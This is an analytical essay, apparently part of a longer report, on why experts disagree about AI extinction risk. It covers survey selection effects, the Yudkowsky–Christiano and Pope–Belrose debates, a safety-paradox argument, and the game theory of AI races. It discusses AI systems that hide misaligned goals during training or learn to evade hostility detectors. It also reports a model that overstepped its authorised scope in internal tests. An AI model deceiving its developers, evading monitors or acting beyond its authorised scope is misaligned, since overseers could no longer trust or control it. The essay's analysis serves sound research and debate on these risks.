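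The other evidence also points away from despair. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at MIT and elsewhere asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual, but only five if practical countermeasures were taken. "Catastrophic" included financial losses above $100 billion, a threshold far below extinction, but the experts thought countermeasures would reduce the risks.

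The same is true of some very high personal estimates. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026)). Irving, who gave the coin-toss estimate, believes the companies could stop unilaterally. If most alignment researchers thought nothing could help, they would have little reason to support a pause, except to gain time.

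### Who joins the field

People who find the arguments for danger convincing are much more likely than others to make AI safety their career, and this alone can make the field look united. Suppose 1,000 students read the case for worrying about AI, and afterwards 800 put the risk at 2% and 200 put it at 30%. If one in 200 of the first group and one in five of the second go into AI safety, the field gains 4 people at 2% and 40 at 30%. The field's median estimate is then 30%, even though the typical student's is 2% and no one in the field has influenced anyone else.

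In the surveys, safety specialists gave the highest estimates of the risk from AI, AI researchers in general gave lower ones, and forecasters gave the lowest. Part of the difference arises because the groups answered different questions. The pattern could also arise because people who are already worried are more likely to join the field, or because people who have studied the danger longest understand it best. Distinguishing these two explanations would require recording people's estimates before they join the field and following them for years.

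Selection also favours hopeful people. Those who conclude that nothing can be done have little reason to stay, and Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. AE Studio found that leaders of alignment organisations were extremely optimistic by temperament. So the field probably attracts people who think the danger is large and then loses those who think the situation is hopeless. If so, strict fatalists would be rarer among current members than among former ones.

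### Deference and closeness

Nobody can check every argument in a technical field, so newcomers rely on people they respect. In written comments to AE Studio, respondents described a small, insular community in which a few thought leaders had too much influence and nobody had a reliable way to correct mistakes. This summary is rough, because AE Studio condensed the comments with a language model and then chose the main points itself. The description resembles the complaint in the previous section about a taboo on criticising Yudkowsky and MIRI.

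AE Studio also asked respondents to guess what their colleagues thought. They guessed well which kinds of research others found promising, but they underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about progress and wrongly assumed that most expected AGI within five years. A plausible reason is that a few prominent pessimists shape how people see the community, though AE Studio did not test this. If so, a newcomer who defers to "what the field thinks" may adopt a gloomier view than most of its members hold.

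Deference also makes a consensus weaker evidence. If 100 people judge a risk independently, many of their errors cancel out, but the errors cancel much less if all 100 have learned from the same essays. In the simplest case, if any two people's errors have correlation r, the average of n judgments is only as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With 100 people and r = 0.5, that is about two independent judgments. Nobody knows the value of r among safety researchers, but it is unlikely to be zero.

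Language models are an extreme case of agreement from shared sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The 10% in its title matches the median among human researchers in December 2024. The models learned from human writing, some of which discusses these estimates, so their answers are hardly 241 independent opinions.

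Physical and social closeness might have a similar effect. Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, who studied the culture of AI safety, argued that its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. This could explain how a shared outlook spreads and lasts, but it doesn't show how much that outlook affects anyone's estimate of the risk. In his fieldwork, Kaplan found wide disagreement about the risk even in the Bay Area, where many of these people know one another, which is a reason to be cautious about this explanation.

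The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. The most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at the same university, Chalmers in Gothenburg, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and some said nobody knew enough to give a number. The three professors may have persuaded one another, or they may have reached the same view separately. The newspaper may also have invited them because they had already spoken out about the risk.

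### Temperament

AE Studio gave its respondents a standard personality test, and alignment researchers scored significantly higher than the general population on neuroticism, or sensitivity to stress and negative emotion. This result alone doesn't show that anxiety causes their pessimism about AI.

The rest of the data makes this doubtful. AE Studio gave the same test to about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work, and they also scored higher on neuroticism than the public. Yet as a group they rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, so neuroticism doesn't reliably lead people to worry about AI in particular. AE Studio also trained a simple program to predict researchers' opinions from their personality and moral values. The best single predictor of support for a pause was how much a person valued liberty.

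The direction of causation is also unclear, since thinking about extinction at work every day may make people more anxious. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, which may explain some of the difference from the public. An anxious temperament can also make someone quicker both to notice real dangers and to imagine false ones.

### Money and attention

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and teacher, thinks that incentives reward what he calls doomsaying. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to readers of his newsletter, The Batch, he argues that companies that train large models can use fear to persuade governments to burden their competitors, including those who give their models away. Entrepreneurs, he says, can impress investors by implying that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. He adds that warnings attract easy publicity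 and let a company or a politician pose as the saviour, and that people who plan to sell help with compliance gain from new rules.

Ng also described how the habit could grow. Someone gives a mild warning, gets attention and praise, and then gives a stronger one. After a few rounds, the person feels obliged to stay consistent with what they said before. This part of his argument applies to sincere people as well as cynical ones, and to non-profits that depend on donors as well as companies.

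He based these observations on experience, not data. He added that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that the substance of the arguments should matter most. His commercial explanations also fit some pessimists much better than others. A company that wants rules for its rivals may profit from fear, but MIRI is asking governments to halt the work of every company, which is unlikely to attract investors.

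Critics of the laboratories make the opposite charge, that staff have financial reasons to believe the risk is manageable. Their jobs pay well, and many own shares that will be worth more if development continues. Coxon, who spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, claimed that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear privately (International Business Times, in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Others cannot check his account of these conversations. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers of her Palisade interview to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

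Ng says people in the industry exaggerate the danger in public, and Coxon says they play it down. Both could be right about different people, or about the same person speaking to investors and then to reporters. But pay has not stopped Hubinger or Nanda from giving estimates of 10% or more while working for the companies they were describing. A desire for attention cannot explain every high estimate either, since Bensinger published his respondents' answers without their names. Money may have more influence on what people do about their estimates. An employee who puts the risk at 10% has to decide whether to stay, and a large income makes it easier to justify staying.

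### What a social cause does and doesn't show

Even if all these explanations are partly true, and many safety researchers are pessimistic because of their friends, their heroes and their anxiety, it does not follow that they are wrong. Inferring that a belief is false from how people came to hold it is called the genetic fallacy. A child of two doctors may believe in germs only because her parents told her about them, but germs still cause disease. Heart specialists probably chose their work because they correctly thought heart disease was important.

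A social cause can still change how much weight an outsider gives to expert opinion. Suppose Clara has studied the arguments and put the risk at 10%, then learns that a hundred safety researchers put it at 50%. How far she should move depends on whether they would be more likely to give that answer if the danger were great than if it were small. If selection and deference would have produced the same hundred answers either way, their agreement is not evidence about the risk. She should then stay at 10% rather than drop to 5%, because she hasn't found any evidence of safety. If she had already raised her estimate because of their agreement, she should return to 10%.

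Safety researchers are influenced by the people around them, but they also read the evidence and argue about it, so their answers are probably worth something. Employers, friends and heroes influence optimists too. Explaining why either side holds its opinions doesn't show whether its arguments are right.

Evidence can at least help settle those arguments. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and technologists. On existential risk, they extracted 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones, and found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and less in their values. The method captures the reasoning guests gave on air, which may not be how they formed their views.

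Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers the catastrophic risks overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds that permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

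## Do the technical arguments show that catastrophe is unavoidable?

The technical arguments give good reasons to think that a superintelligence built with today's methods would be dangerous, but they do not show that catastrophe is unavoidable. Yudkowsky, who set them out most fully, does not claim that they do. He writes in "AGI Ruin" that human scientists could overcome every difficulty on his list if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. That passage was already in the forum version.

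Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future containing the simple ideas that turned out to work. Without it, he argues, they will be trying new ideas under time pressure and won't get another chance after their first failure with a dangerous system.

His standard for success is low. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for a proof of safety or for a machine that shares every human value. He thinks present methods will fail to meet even this standard.

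### The case in four steps

"AGI Ruin" has more than forty entries, and Yudkowsky and Soares made much the same argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Four claims make up most of that argument.

1. Training shapes behaviour without fixing inner goals. Developers reward what a system does, but they have no general way to put a particular goal inside it or to check which goal it has. Yudkowsky's main example is evolution. Natural selection favoured one thing, the passing on of genes, yet it produced creatures who invented contraception. A system that cares about people and a system that has worked out that kindness earns rewards could behave identically during training. If this is right, a superintelligence trained today would very likely have the wrong goals. That outcome would not be unavoidable, because training might produce good enough goals by luck, or researchers might learn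 to check them.

2. Methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones. Nobody can train an AI not to kill people by letting it kill them and marking it down. Developers have to train it where mistakes are harmless and rely on the good behaviour carrying over. Some problems may also appear late. Yudkowsky suggests that if deceiving one's makers is a typical problem in this respect, about half of the others will first appear after it does. This supports "very likely", but only for someone who expects a large gap between the systems people can safely test and the systems that could kill them.

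3. The first serious failure cannot be corrected. Engineers usually learn from wreckage, but nobody learns from a failure that kills everyone. Yudkowsky traces practically all of the lethality to this point. It makes a failure final without making it any more probable, so on its own it supports neither "very likely" nor "unavoidable".

4. Nobody has a plan that meets these points. Yudkowsky writes that the worlds that survive have plans, and that key people in them look for flaws in their own proposals. He thinks that a billion dollars given to the existing field would produce mostly noise. If superintelligence arrives soon, the lack of a plan makes disaster very likely. It does not make disaster unavoidable, since somebody may still find a plan, and people without one can decline to build the system.

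Together, these claims support the conditional in the book's title as very probable rather than certain. Fatalism also requires the premise that somebody will build superintelligence before anybody solves alignment. These claims do not support that premise, because it is about politics and industry, and no fact about neural networks can establish it.

### Can training produce the right goals?

In 2023 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1% in their essay "AI is easy to control". *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes several of its main passages. Pope and Belrose compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents cannot see or edit the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on praise, punishment and good examples, yet most people turn out reasonably kind. Developers have far more control,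 they argue, because they can read and change every number in a neural network.

Developers train AI systems mostly through gradient descent, a procedure that works out which small change to each number in the network would improve the system's results. Pope and Belrose think this makes it hard for a system to keep a secret plan to kill people, because training could put any part of the network devoted to the plan to better use, and so would tend to remove the plan.

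Pope also disputes the comparison with evolution. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he argues that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them want it for its own sake. He says modern AI systems encounter human values directly during training, so they do have the concept their developers want them to act on.

Soares (2023) replied to the essay in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, though he admitted that he had only skimmed it. He accused Pope and Belrose of confusing knowing what people want with caring about it. Everyone agrees that a superintelligence would know, he wrote, and the hard part is making it care. He also thought that good behaviour so far proved little. Successfully training squirrels to reproduce, he argued, would not show that cleverer squirrels would never invent birth control.

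Pope replied that Soares had misread them. Their claim was about which ideas a system comes to base its decisions on, and in what order. They think human values are easy to learn and easy to connect to decisions, so as systems improve, people will get an aligned one before one that could destroy civilisation by itself. He also objected that evolution and machine learning work too differently for anyone to predict the results of machine learning from those of evolution.

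Yudkowsky argues against this ordering. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions. But if the system's goal matches the developers' goal in every training case and differs only elsewhere, it makes no mistakes for training to correct. He therefore expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than good intentions do.

Soares is right that evidence cannot decide between two theories that both predict it. If "AI is easy to steer" and "AI will behave until it is strong enough not to" both predict well-behaved assistants today, then such assistants should not reassure anyone much. For the same reason, pessimists cannot use the behaviour of present systems as support. They have to rely on general reasoning about goals and on the evolutionary example, which is a single case.

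In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) takes a position in between. He accepts that many different motives could lead an AI to behave well in training, since behaving well protects its influence. But he thinks AI training is more like animal breeding than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely be friendly throughout the present range of human behaviour. He is less sure about minds far outside that range.

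Byrnes finds many of the optimistic claims, and some of the pessimistic ones, plausible for systems trained like today's language models. But he doubts whether the most powerful future systems will resemble today's, and expects them to work more like a brain and keep learning while they think. A person can keep a secret wish for years without the brain erasing it, so he doubts that training would reliably remove such wishes from a brain-like machine. Part of Pope and Belrose's argument may still apply, since developers could edit the numbers in that machine too, but they would lose the evidence from experience with language models.

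Byrnes would remain pessimistic even if somebody found an easy technical solution, because he expects some people not to use it. In his view, someone will want an AI that pursues profit or victory in war as hard as it can, and someone else will build one to see what happens. He thinks nobody who weighs this carefully could put the chance of catastrophe as low as 1%, though he accepts that reasonable people can disagree a good deal. This worry is as much about people as about machines, which helps explain why better alignment research might not lower a pessimist's estimate very much.

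### What people can learn beforehand

Christiano agrees with more of "AGI Ruin" than most critics do. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, and that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he objects that Yudkowsky treats this last point as if it meant people can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. A parachutist may not survive a mistake on her first jump, but she can still practise on the ground and test the parachute with sandbags.

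Researchers can already do some preparation, such as building small models that show alignment failures, studying how those models work internally, and working on unsolved theoretical questions. One commenter privately wrote down objections to "AGI Ruin" before reading Christiano's, and the two lists overlapped considerably, including on the value of trial and error before the critical attempt. Their agreement is therefore a little more informative than if the commenter had read Christiano's list first, though both had probably read much of the same literature.

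Yudkowsky replies that researchers can try to induce dangerous behaviour early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee every problem that matters, reproduce each one in the right form, and find solutions that still work on a far more capable system. He also expects many safeguards to fail at about the same time, after a sudden gain in ability. He compares this to human history, in which he says people spent tens of thousands of years behaving roughly in line with what evolution selected for, then departed from it during one rapid burst of technological progress.

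Christiano argues that developers train each generation of AI continuously as it becomes more capable, so they never need to take a method from a harmless system and apply it straight to an overwhelmingly powerful one. He also thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to treat deception as a barrier to studying all the later problems. People can study deception in advance, and although they die if they fail to solve it, solving it lets them go on to study the problems that follow. Deception therefore adds a difficulty without making the later problems unsolvable.

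Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how well people could check an AI's work. Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence's plan to an air conditioner shown to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study the whole design and still not see why cold air comes out. In Christiano's experience, checking research is much easier than producing it in almost every field. If that remains true for alignment research, people could use AI to do much of the work before they understood how to do it themselves.

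The most important technical disagreement may be whether that help will arrive early enough. Christiano thinks AI systems will be able to speed up alignment research substantially before they can overpower humanity. Soares expects researchers who learn how a neural network works to find ways to make it more capable before they learn how to align it. To use their understanding for alignment, they would have to hold off on improving the system in the meantime, even as improvements became easier to make. He also expects their first theory of AI minds to fail outside the conditions in which they tested it, as Newton's mechanics failed at high energies.

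Yudkowsky argues that reading an AI's thoughts would help less than it seems. If developers built a detector for hostile plans and then trained their AI until the detector stopped going off, some of that training would make the AI less hostile, and some would make its hostility harder to detect. Christiano agrees that the problem is hard and that many people are too optimistic about it, but he thinks Yudkowsky knows little about the current state of this research and is far too confident that it will fail.

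Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. In his view, this lack of pressure makes the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem only somewhat harder. This may be the most worrying part of his reply, because he thinks the science could go well.

### How much a missing plan proves

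Christiano concedes that no current alignment plan is particularly likely to work without a lot of revision, and he would like a clearer one. But he doesn't believe that humanity has the kind of plan Yudkowsky looks for even in the futures where it survives, and he sees no reason to defer to Yudkowsky on this. Many research programmes succeed even though nobody could have written down the solution at the start.

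Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky moves too quickly from saying that a method does not solve the problem to concluding that research on it will not help. Future researchers can choose the details, so refuting one version of a method does not refute every version they might try. For example, MIRI looked for a mathematical description of an agent that would let people switch it off, and did not find one. Yudkowsky cites this as support for his view that such an agent is unworkable. Christiano calls it weak evidence, since few people have worked on the problem and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields solve routinely.

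Even so, one person's failure to solve a problem he has thought about for twenty years can be evidence of how hard it is. How strong that evidence is depends partly on his judgment in other cases. Christiano points out that Yudkowsky wrongly bet that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, which they later found, and that he expected advanced AI to come from a small group when it came from a large industry. Two errors are too few to measure anybody's reliability, but they count against relying on his intuition about how research goes.

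Part of the disagreement is about whether many things must all go right or one success could be enough. Yudkowsky describes a series of obstacles, any one of which could be fatal. If there were ten independent obstacles and researchers had an 80% chance of overcoming each, they would overcome all ten about 11% of the time. Christiano describes several independent hopes, any one of which might be enough. If there were four such hopes, each with a 15% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 48% of the time.

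The numbers are invented, but they show how two people could agree about every difficulty and still reach very different totals. In practice, neither the obstacles nor the hopes are independent. One insight might remove five obstacles, and one bad surprise, such as a system that had learned to cheat on every test, might defeat all four hopes. The total can be 0% or 100% only if someone assumes certainty at the start.

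### Evidence from 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems doing research had mitigated ten chosen alignment failures. This fits Christiano's prediction that AI would start to help with alignment before it became catastrophically dangerous, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that this kind of research produces only noise.

This result does little to answer the strongest part of the pessimists' case. The ten failures were already known, whereas Yudkowsky worries most about failures that have not yet appeared. Mitigating a failure also doesn't necessarily remove its cause, and a good result on ten chosen cases may not carry over to others. The company was also reporting on its own research, so it had an interest in the result.

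The other event suggests that control is difficult. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could read and change every parameter in the model, which is the advantage Pope and Belrose emphasise, and the model still did not obey reliably. Their 1% was an estimate of extinction, so an AI that oversteps its instructions does not refute it. But it makes "easy to control" harder to defend as a description of what developers can do now.

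The same event is also awkward for fatalists, because the tests caught the problem and the company held the model back. When Yudkowsky explained his despair in 2022, he described a scene in which managers heard a warning and carried on. OpenAI's warning was easier to act on because it came from a visible failure rather than a suspicion about hidden intentions, and a company loses less by delaying a release than by giving up the research. A pessimist could add that a more capable system might have behaved well until after its release. Still, OpenAI found a fault in a powerful system, and people survived to work on it. Christiano expects this kind of learning to continue, while Yudkowsky expects it to run out.

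### Could safety work increase the harm?

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne assume that AI threatens humanity's existence and argue that work to make it safer may itself be dangerous. They present the argument as a puzzle, since anyone who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise to give up.

"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" starts with a rock climber who you are certain will fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. If she falls now she will break a few bones, and if she falls later she will die. The paper concludes that you should not give her the chalk.

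In the same way, they suggest, a safety measure may prevent the small accidents that would have happened while AI was weak. Developers then go on making it stronger, and when it does fail it does more damage. The philosophers first state this with certainty at every step, and then in a looser form that allows for luck, such as pillows and spikes scattered at the foot of the cliff. The looser form has four premises:

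1. Certain Failure: a safety failure will occur. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. Common Decency: if you expect an action to make things go worse, you shouldn't do it.

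Cappelen and colleagues' argument applies only to safety measures that let a danger keep growing. Sterilising a scalpel or locking a door is not such a measure, since neither makes scalpels more dangerous or burglars stronger. Showing that safety work makes AI disasters rarer does not answer the argument, because AI becomes stronger during the longer wait for the next disaster.

The first reply they consider is optimism, which denies that failure is certain. It requires safety to improve faster than danger grows, and they raise three objections. The first, bottlenecking, is that safety depends on fallible people and devices, such as regulators, programmers and off switches, which can only become so reliable. The second, the perfection barrier, is that safety requires precision while destruction does not, so each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last. The third, equilibrium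 fluctuation, is that even if stronger AI helps safety and harm equally, the balance between them will still fluctuate. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor, who both grow stronger, so the later Luthor gains his first brief advantage, the worse the disaster.

These objections show that lasting safety is hard, but not that catastrophe is certain. Suppose the chance of a failure is 1% in the first year. If it stays at 1% forever, a failure will eventually happen, with a 63% chance that it comes within a century. If the annual risk instead halves every ten years, the chance of never having a failure is about 82%. So the premise that catastrophe is unavoidable depends on whether the annual risk has a floor above zero that nobody can lower. Bottlenecking is a reason to think it does, but the philosophers mostly assert this rather than demonstrate it. People could also stop making AI stronger,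 and the danger would then stop growing.

Another reply is mitigation, which accepts that a failure will happen and tries to limit the harm. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to spread. But they think the same three obstacles apply to mitigating a final catastrophe, and that undoing damage is harder than preventing it. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a stone, but cancelling the ripple takes great skill, and nobody can bring back the dead. They add that mitigation could change when failures happen. If it makes some come earlier and others later, the extra harm from the later ones may outweigh the harm avoided by the earlier ones, because damage grows steeply as AI becomes more powerful.

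They concede that the argument may not apply to a safety measure that both prevents failures and limits the harm they do. If somebody fixes handles to the rock, the climber is less likely to fall, and when she does, she can grab a handle to slow herself down. She may climb higher and still suffer less harm on average. Some real safety measures may be exceptions of this kind. Tight limits on what an AI system can access, for example, make an accident less likely and also reduce the harm it can do.

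The remaining reply, holism, is that safety work does make the first failure worse, but the first failure is the wrong thing to judge it by. One version is that a bad first accident teaches people more than a mild one. The philosophers answer that if using chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. Another version is that AI may do so much good that the final disaster is worth it. The philosophers consider this a dangerous gamble, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus.

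The version of the objection that gives Cappelen and colleagues the most trouble involves a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will kill fifteen times as many people, but you should obviously still save the village. So even if catastrophe is coming whatever we do, it makes sense to prevent smaller disasters on the way. They accept the example but reply that AI may be different, because a smaller disaster might frighten people into preventing a larger one, and making AI look safe might attract money that brings the catastrophe forward. They concede that the overall effect is complicated.

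For this reason, Getting Worse is the weakest premise. It assumes that the size of the first failure indicates how badly everything will go, which is true only in special cases. Suppose that without safety work, AI accidents in four successive years would kill 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million people, a total of 11.11 million. If safety work prevents the accidents in the first and third years, the first accident to occur kills 100,000 people instead of 10,000, but the total falls to 10.1 million.

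The philosophers' conclusion follows if the earliest accident would have made everyone stop, because then 10,000 people die without safety work and 100,000 die with it. But if people stop only after a single accident kills 100,000, then 110,000 die without safety work and 100,000 die with it, so safety work slightly reduces the death toll. Which case applies depends on how governments and companies react to accidents of different sizes, which is a question about history and politics. The philosophers consider a version of this possibility in a footnote. They call it somewhat naive to think that only a large failure would end the climbing, but admit that they have no decisive argument against it.

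The Comparison premise is also open to doubt. The chalk in the story can only help the climber go up, whereas some safety work is like a warning to come down. For example, OpenAI's safety tests led it to withhold a stronger model from the public. The premise is more convincing for safety work whose main effect is to make a stronger product fit to sell.

The argument also doesn't support fatalism about extinction, even if every premise is true. Certain Failure concerns an accident that kills 10,000 people, which is far short of the end of humanity. Cappelen and colleagues say that complete confidence in an AI Armageddon would be implausible, since a superintelligence might ignore us as we ignore ants. They also list a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their argument.

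## Is the race to build stronger AI unstoppable, and does believing so keep it going?

AI companies can slow down, and in 2026 two of the leading ones did. It is less clear whether anyone could stop all of them, or slow them for years. Race fatalism, the belief that nobody could do either, probably helps keep the race going. How much this belief matters depends on what the competitors would gain by racing even if they trusted one another.

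### "Someone else will build it"

Yudkowsky gave the gloomiest version of race fatalism in 2022, when he claimed that if more careful laboratories held back, Facebook would destroy the world a year later. Laboratory leaders reason in a similar way but conclude that careful people should build the technology first. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the transition ahead "turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Later that year he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or simply hand it to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

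Amodei's fatalism, if that is the right word, is only about whether AI development can be stopped. In the second essay he argues that the odds of disaster depend on what developers and governments do, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. He also thinks companies can and should slow down.

The imaginary managers in Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post go further. They carry on after a warning partly because, if it is true, nobody can do anything about it. This is the idle argument again, and it turns the seriousness of a warning into a reason to ignore it. The managers also overlook that their rival's managers may be reasoning the same way.

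In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who leads the AI Impacts surveys, suggested that people who worry about AI have a related tendency to treat any force above zero as unlimited. They dismiss a delay as worthless if it can't last forever, and a regulation if it wouldn't block every dangerous project. She admitted that this description might be unfair. People who do reason this way will give up on measures that would help a good deal.

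### A game in which pessimists prove themselves right

Suppose two laboratories must each choose to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the laboratory making the choice.

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 7 | 4 |

Two rival laboratories do best if both pause, because that gives them time to make the technology safe. If only one pauses, it gets nothing, because its rival takes the market and may also cause an accident.

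Let p be the probability, in one director's opinion, that the other laboratory will pause. Pausing is then worth 10p to her on average, and racing is worth 7p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 3p. Pausing is better only if

10p > 4 + 3p, so p > 4/7, or about 57%.

If both directors put the chance that the other will pause at 40%, pausing looks worth 4 and racing 5.2, so both race. Each gets 4 and sees the other race, as she thought likely. If both had put the chance at 70%, pausing would have looked worth 7 and racing 6.1, so both would have paused and got 10. Only the directors' opinions of each other differ between the two cases; the laboratories, technology and rewards are the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

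Trust is harder when there are more rivals. Suppose that one racer is enough to spoil the pause for everyone else, and that a laboratory has six rivals, each with a 90% chance of pausing. If they decide independently, the chance that all six pause is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, which is below the threshold. So a director can think each competitor will probably pause and still decide to race. Yudkowsky's remark about Facebook is sensible in this respect.

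In this game, information can be as useful as law, because anything that convinces each laboratory that the others are really pausing, such as inspectors in their offices, can move everyone from the bad outcome to the good one. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders wrote that their company had paused work on its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that laboratories make such decisions without knowing what their rivals are doing.

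### When trust is not enough

Now suppose a laboratory that races alone gets 12 instead of 7, perhaps because the first superintelligence would bring enormous profits or military power. Racing is then worth 12p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 8p, and pausing is still worth 10p. Racing is better for any p from 0 to 1. Even a director who is certain that her rival will pause does better by racing, with 12 instead of 10. Both laboratories therefore race and get 4 each, although both would have preferred a joint pause.

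If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, optimism will not solve it. Race fatalists are then right that trust alone will fail, and they are not causing the race by expecting it.

They would still be wrong to conclude that nothing can stop it, because a government can change the payoffs. With a fine of 3 on any laboratory that races, a lone racer gets 9 and two racers get 1 each. Pausing is then the better choice if the rival is more likely than not to pause, so the game is a stag hunt again. With a fine of 5, pausing is better whatever the rival does. However, no government can fine all the racers when they are in different countries.

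Much of the dispute is over how much a lone racer would gain. US President Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Grace argued against that view in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), saying that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI itself.

If Grace is right, the payoff might be 0 whether one side races or both do, so racing would never be better than pausing. Her 2022 essay compared such an AI to a useless machine that nobody bothers to build, and noted that the world needs no treaty against eating sand because hardly anyone wants to eat it. The most frightening technical forecast would therefore end the race if all the racers believed it. They keep going partly because they think they have a good chance of building the technology safely, and whether they are right depends on the technical questions in the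 previous section.

### Racing carelessly

In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman assumed that teams were racing to build AI and asked how much safety they would sacrifice to win. In their model, each team has a skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and s is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

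Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how skilled anyone is, including themselves. The level of safety from which no team gains by departing is then

s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the winner causes a disaster half the time. If enmity were halved (e = 0.5), both teams would choose complete safety. With five teams and full enmity, the safety level falls to one fifth, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. These figures come from a simple model and don't estimate real-world risk, but they show that hostility alone can make competent people reckless, even if the technology is no harder to build safely.

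Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities and their own. Teams that know they are almost level have a strong reason to take risks. This complicates the case for openness. OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict the next word of a text, which it treats as a rough guide to their intelligence. Such figures could help laboratories agree on limits, but without limits, a company could also learn from them that it is only slightly behind. Telling rivals about safety precautions carries less of this risk than telling them about abilities.

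*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, distinguishes the danger of an actual race, in which developers neglect safety, from the danger of talking about one. Such talk can make countries feel insecure and treat possible partners as enemies, even if no race has begun. In the model above, such talk raises e.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a well-known example of such a mistaken belief. Many Americans thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful. The mistake had helped to start the American missile programme, but by then other motives were keeping it going, and the United States went on to build about a thousand missiles.

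Policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany also present AI as an inevitable and disruptive force, according to an earlier study that Oldenburg and Papyshev discuss in *The Stories We Govern By*. The study's researchers described a "lock-in" effect, in which governments that have invested want returns and governments that have made promises have to keep them. A belief in inevitability could plausibly confirm itself this way. But documents alone cannot show how much of the spending the belief caused, since the same governments also expected AI to make them richer.

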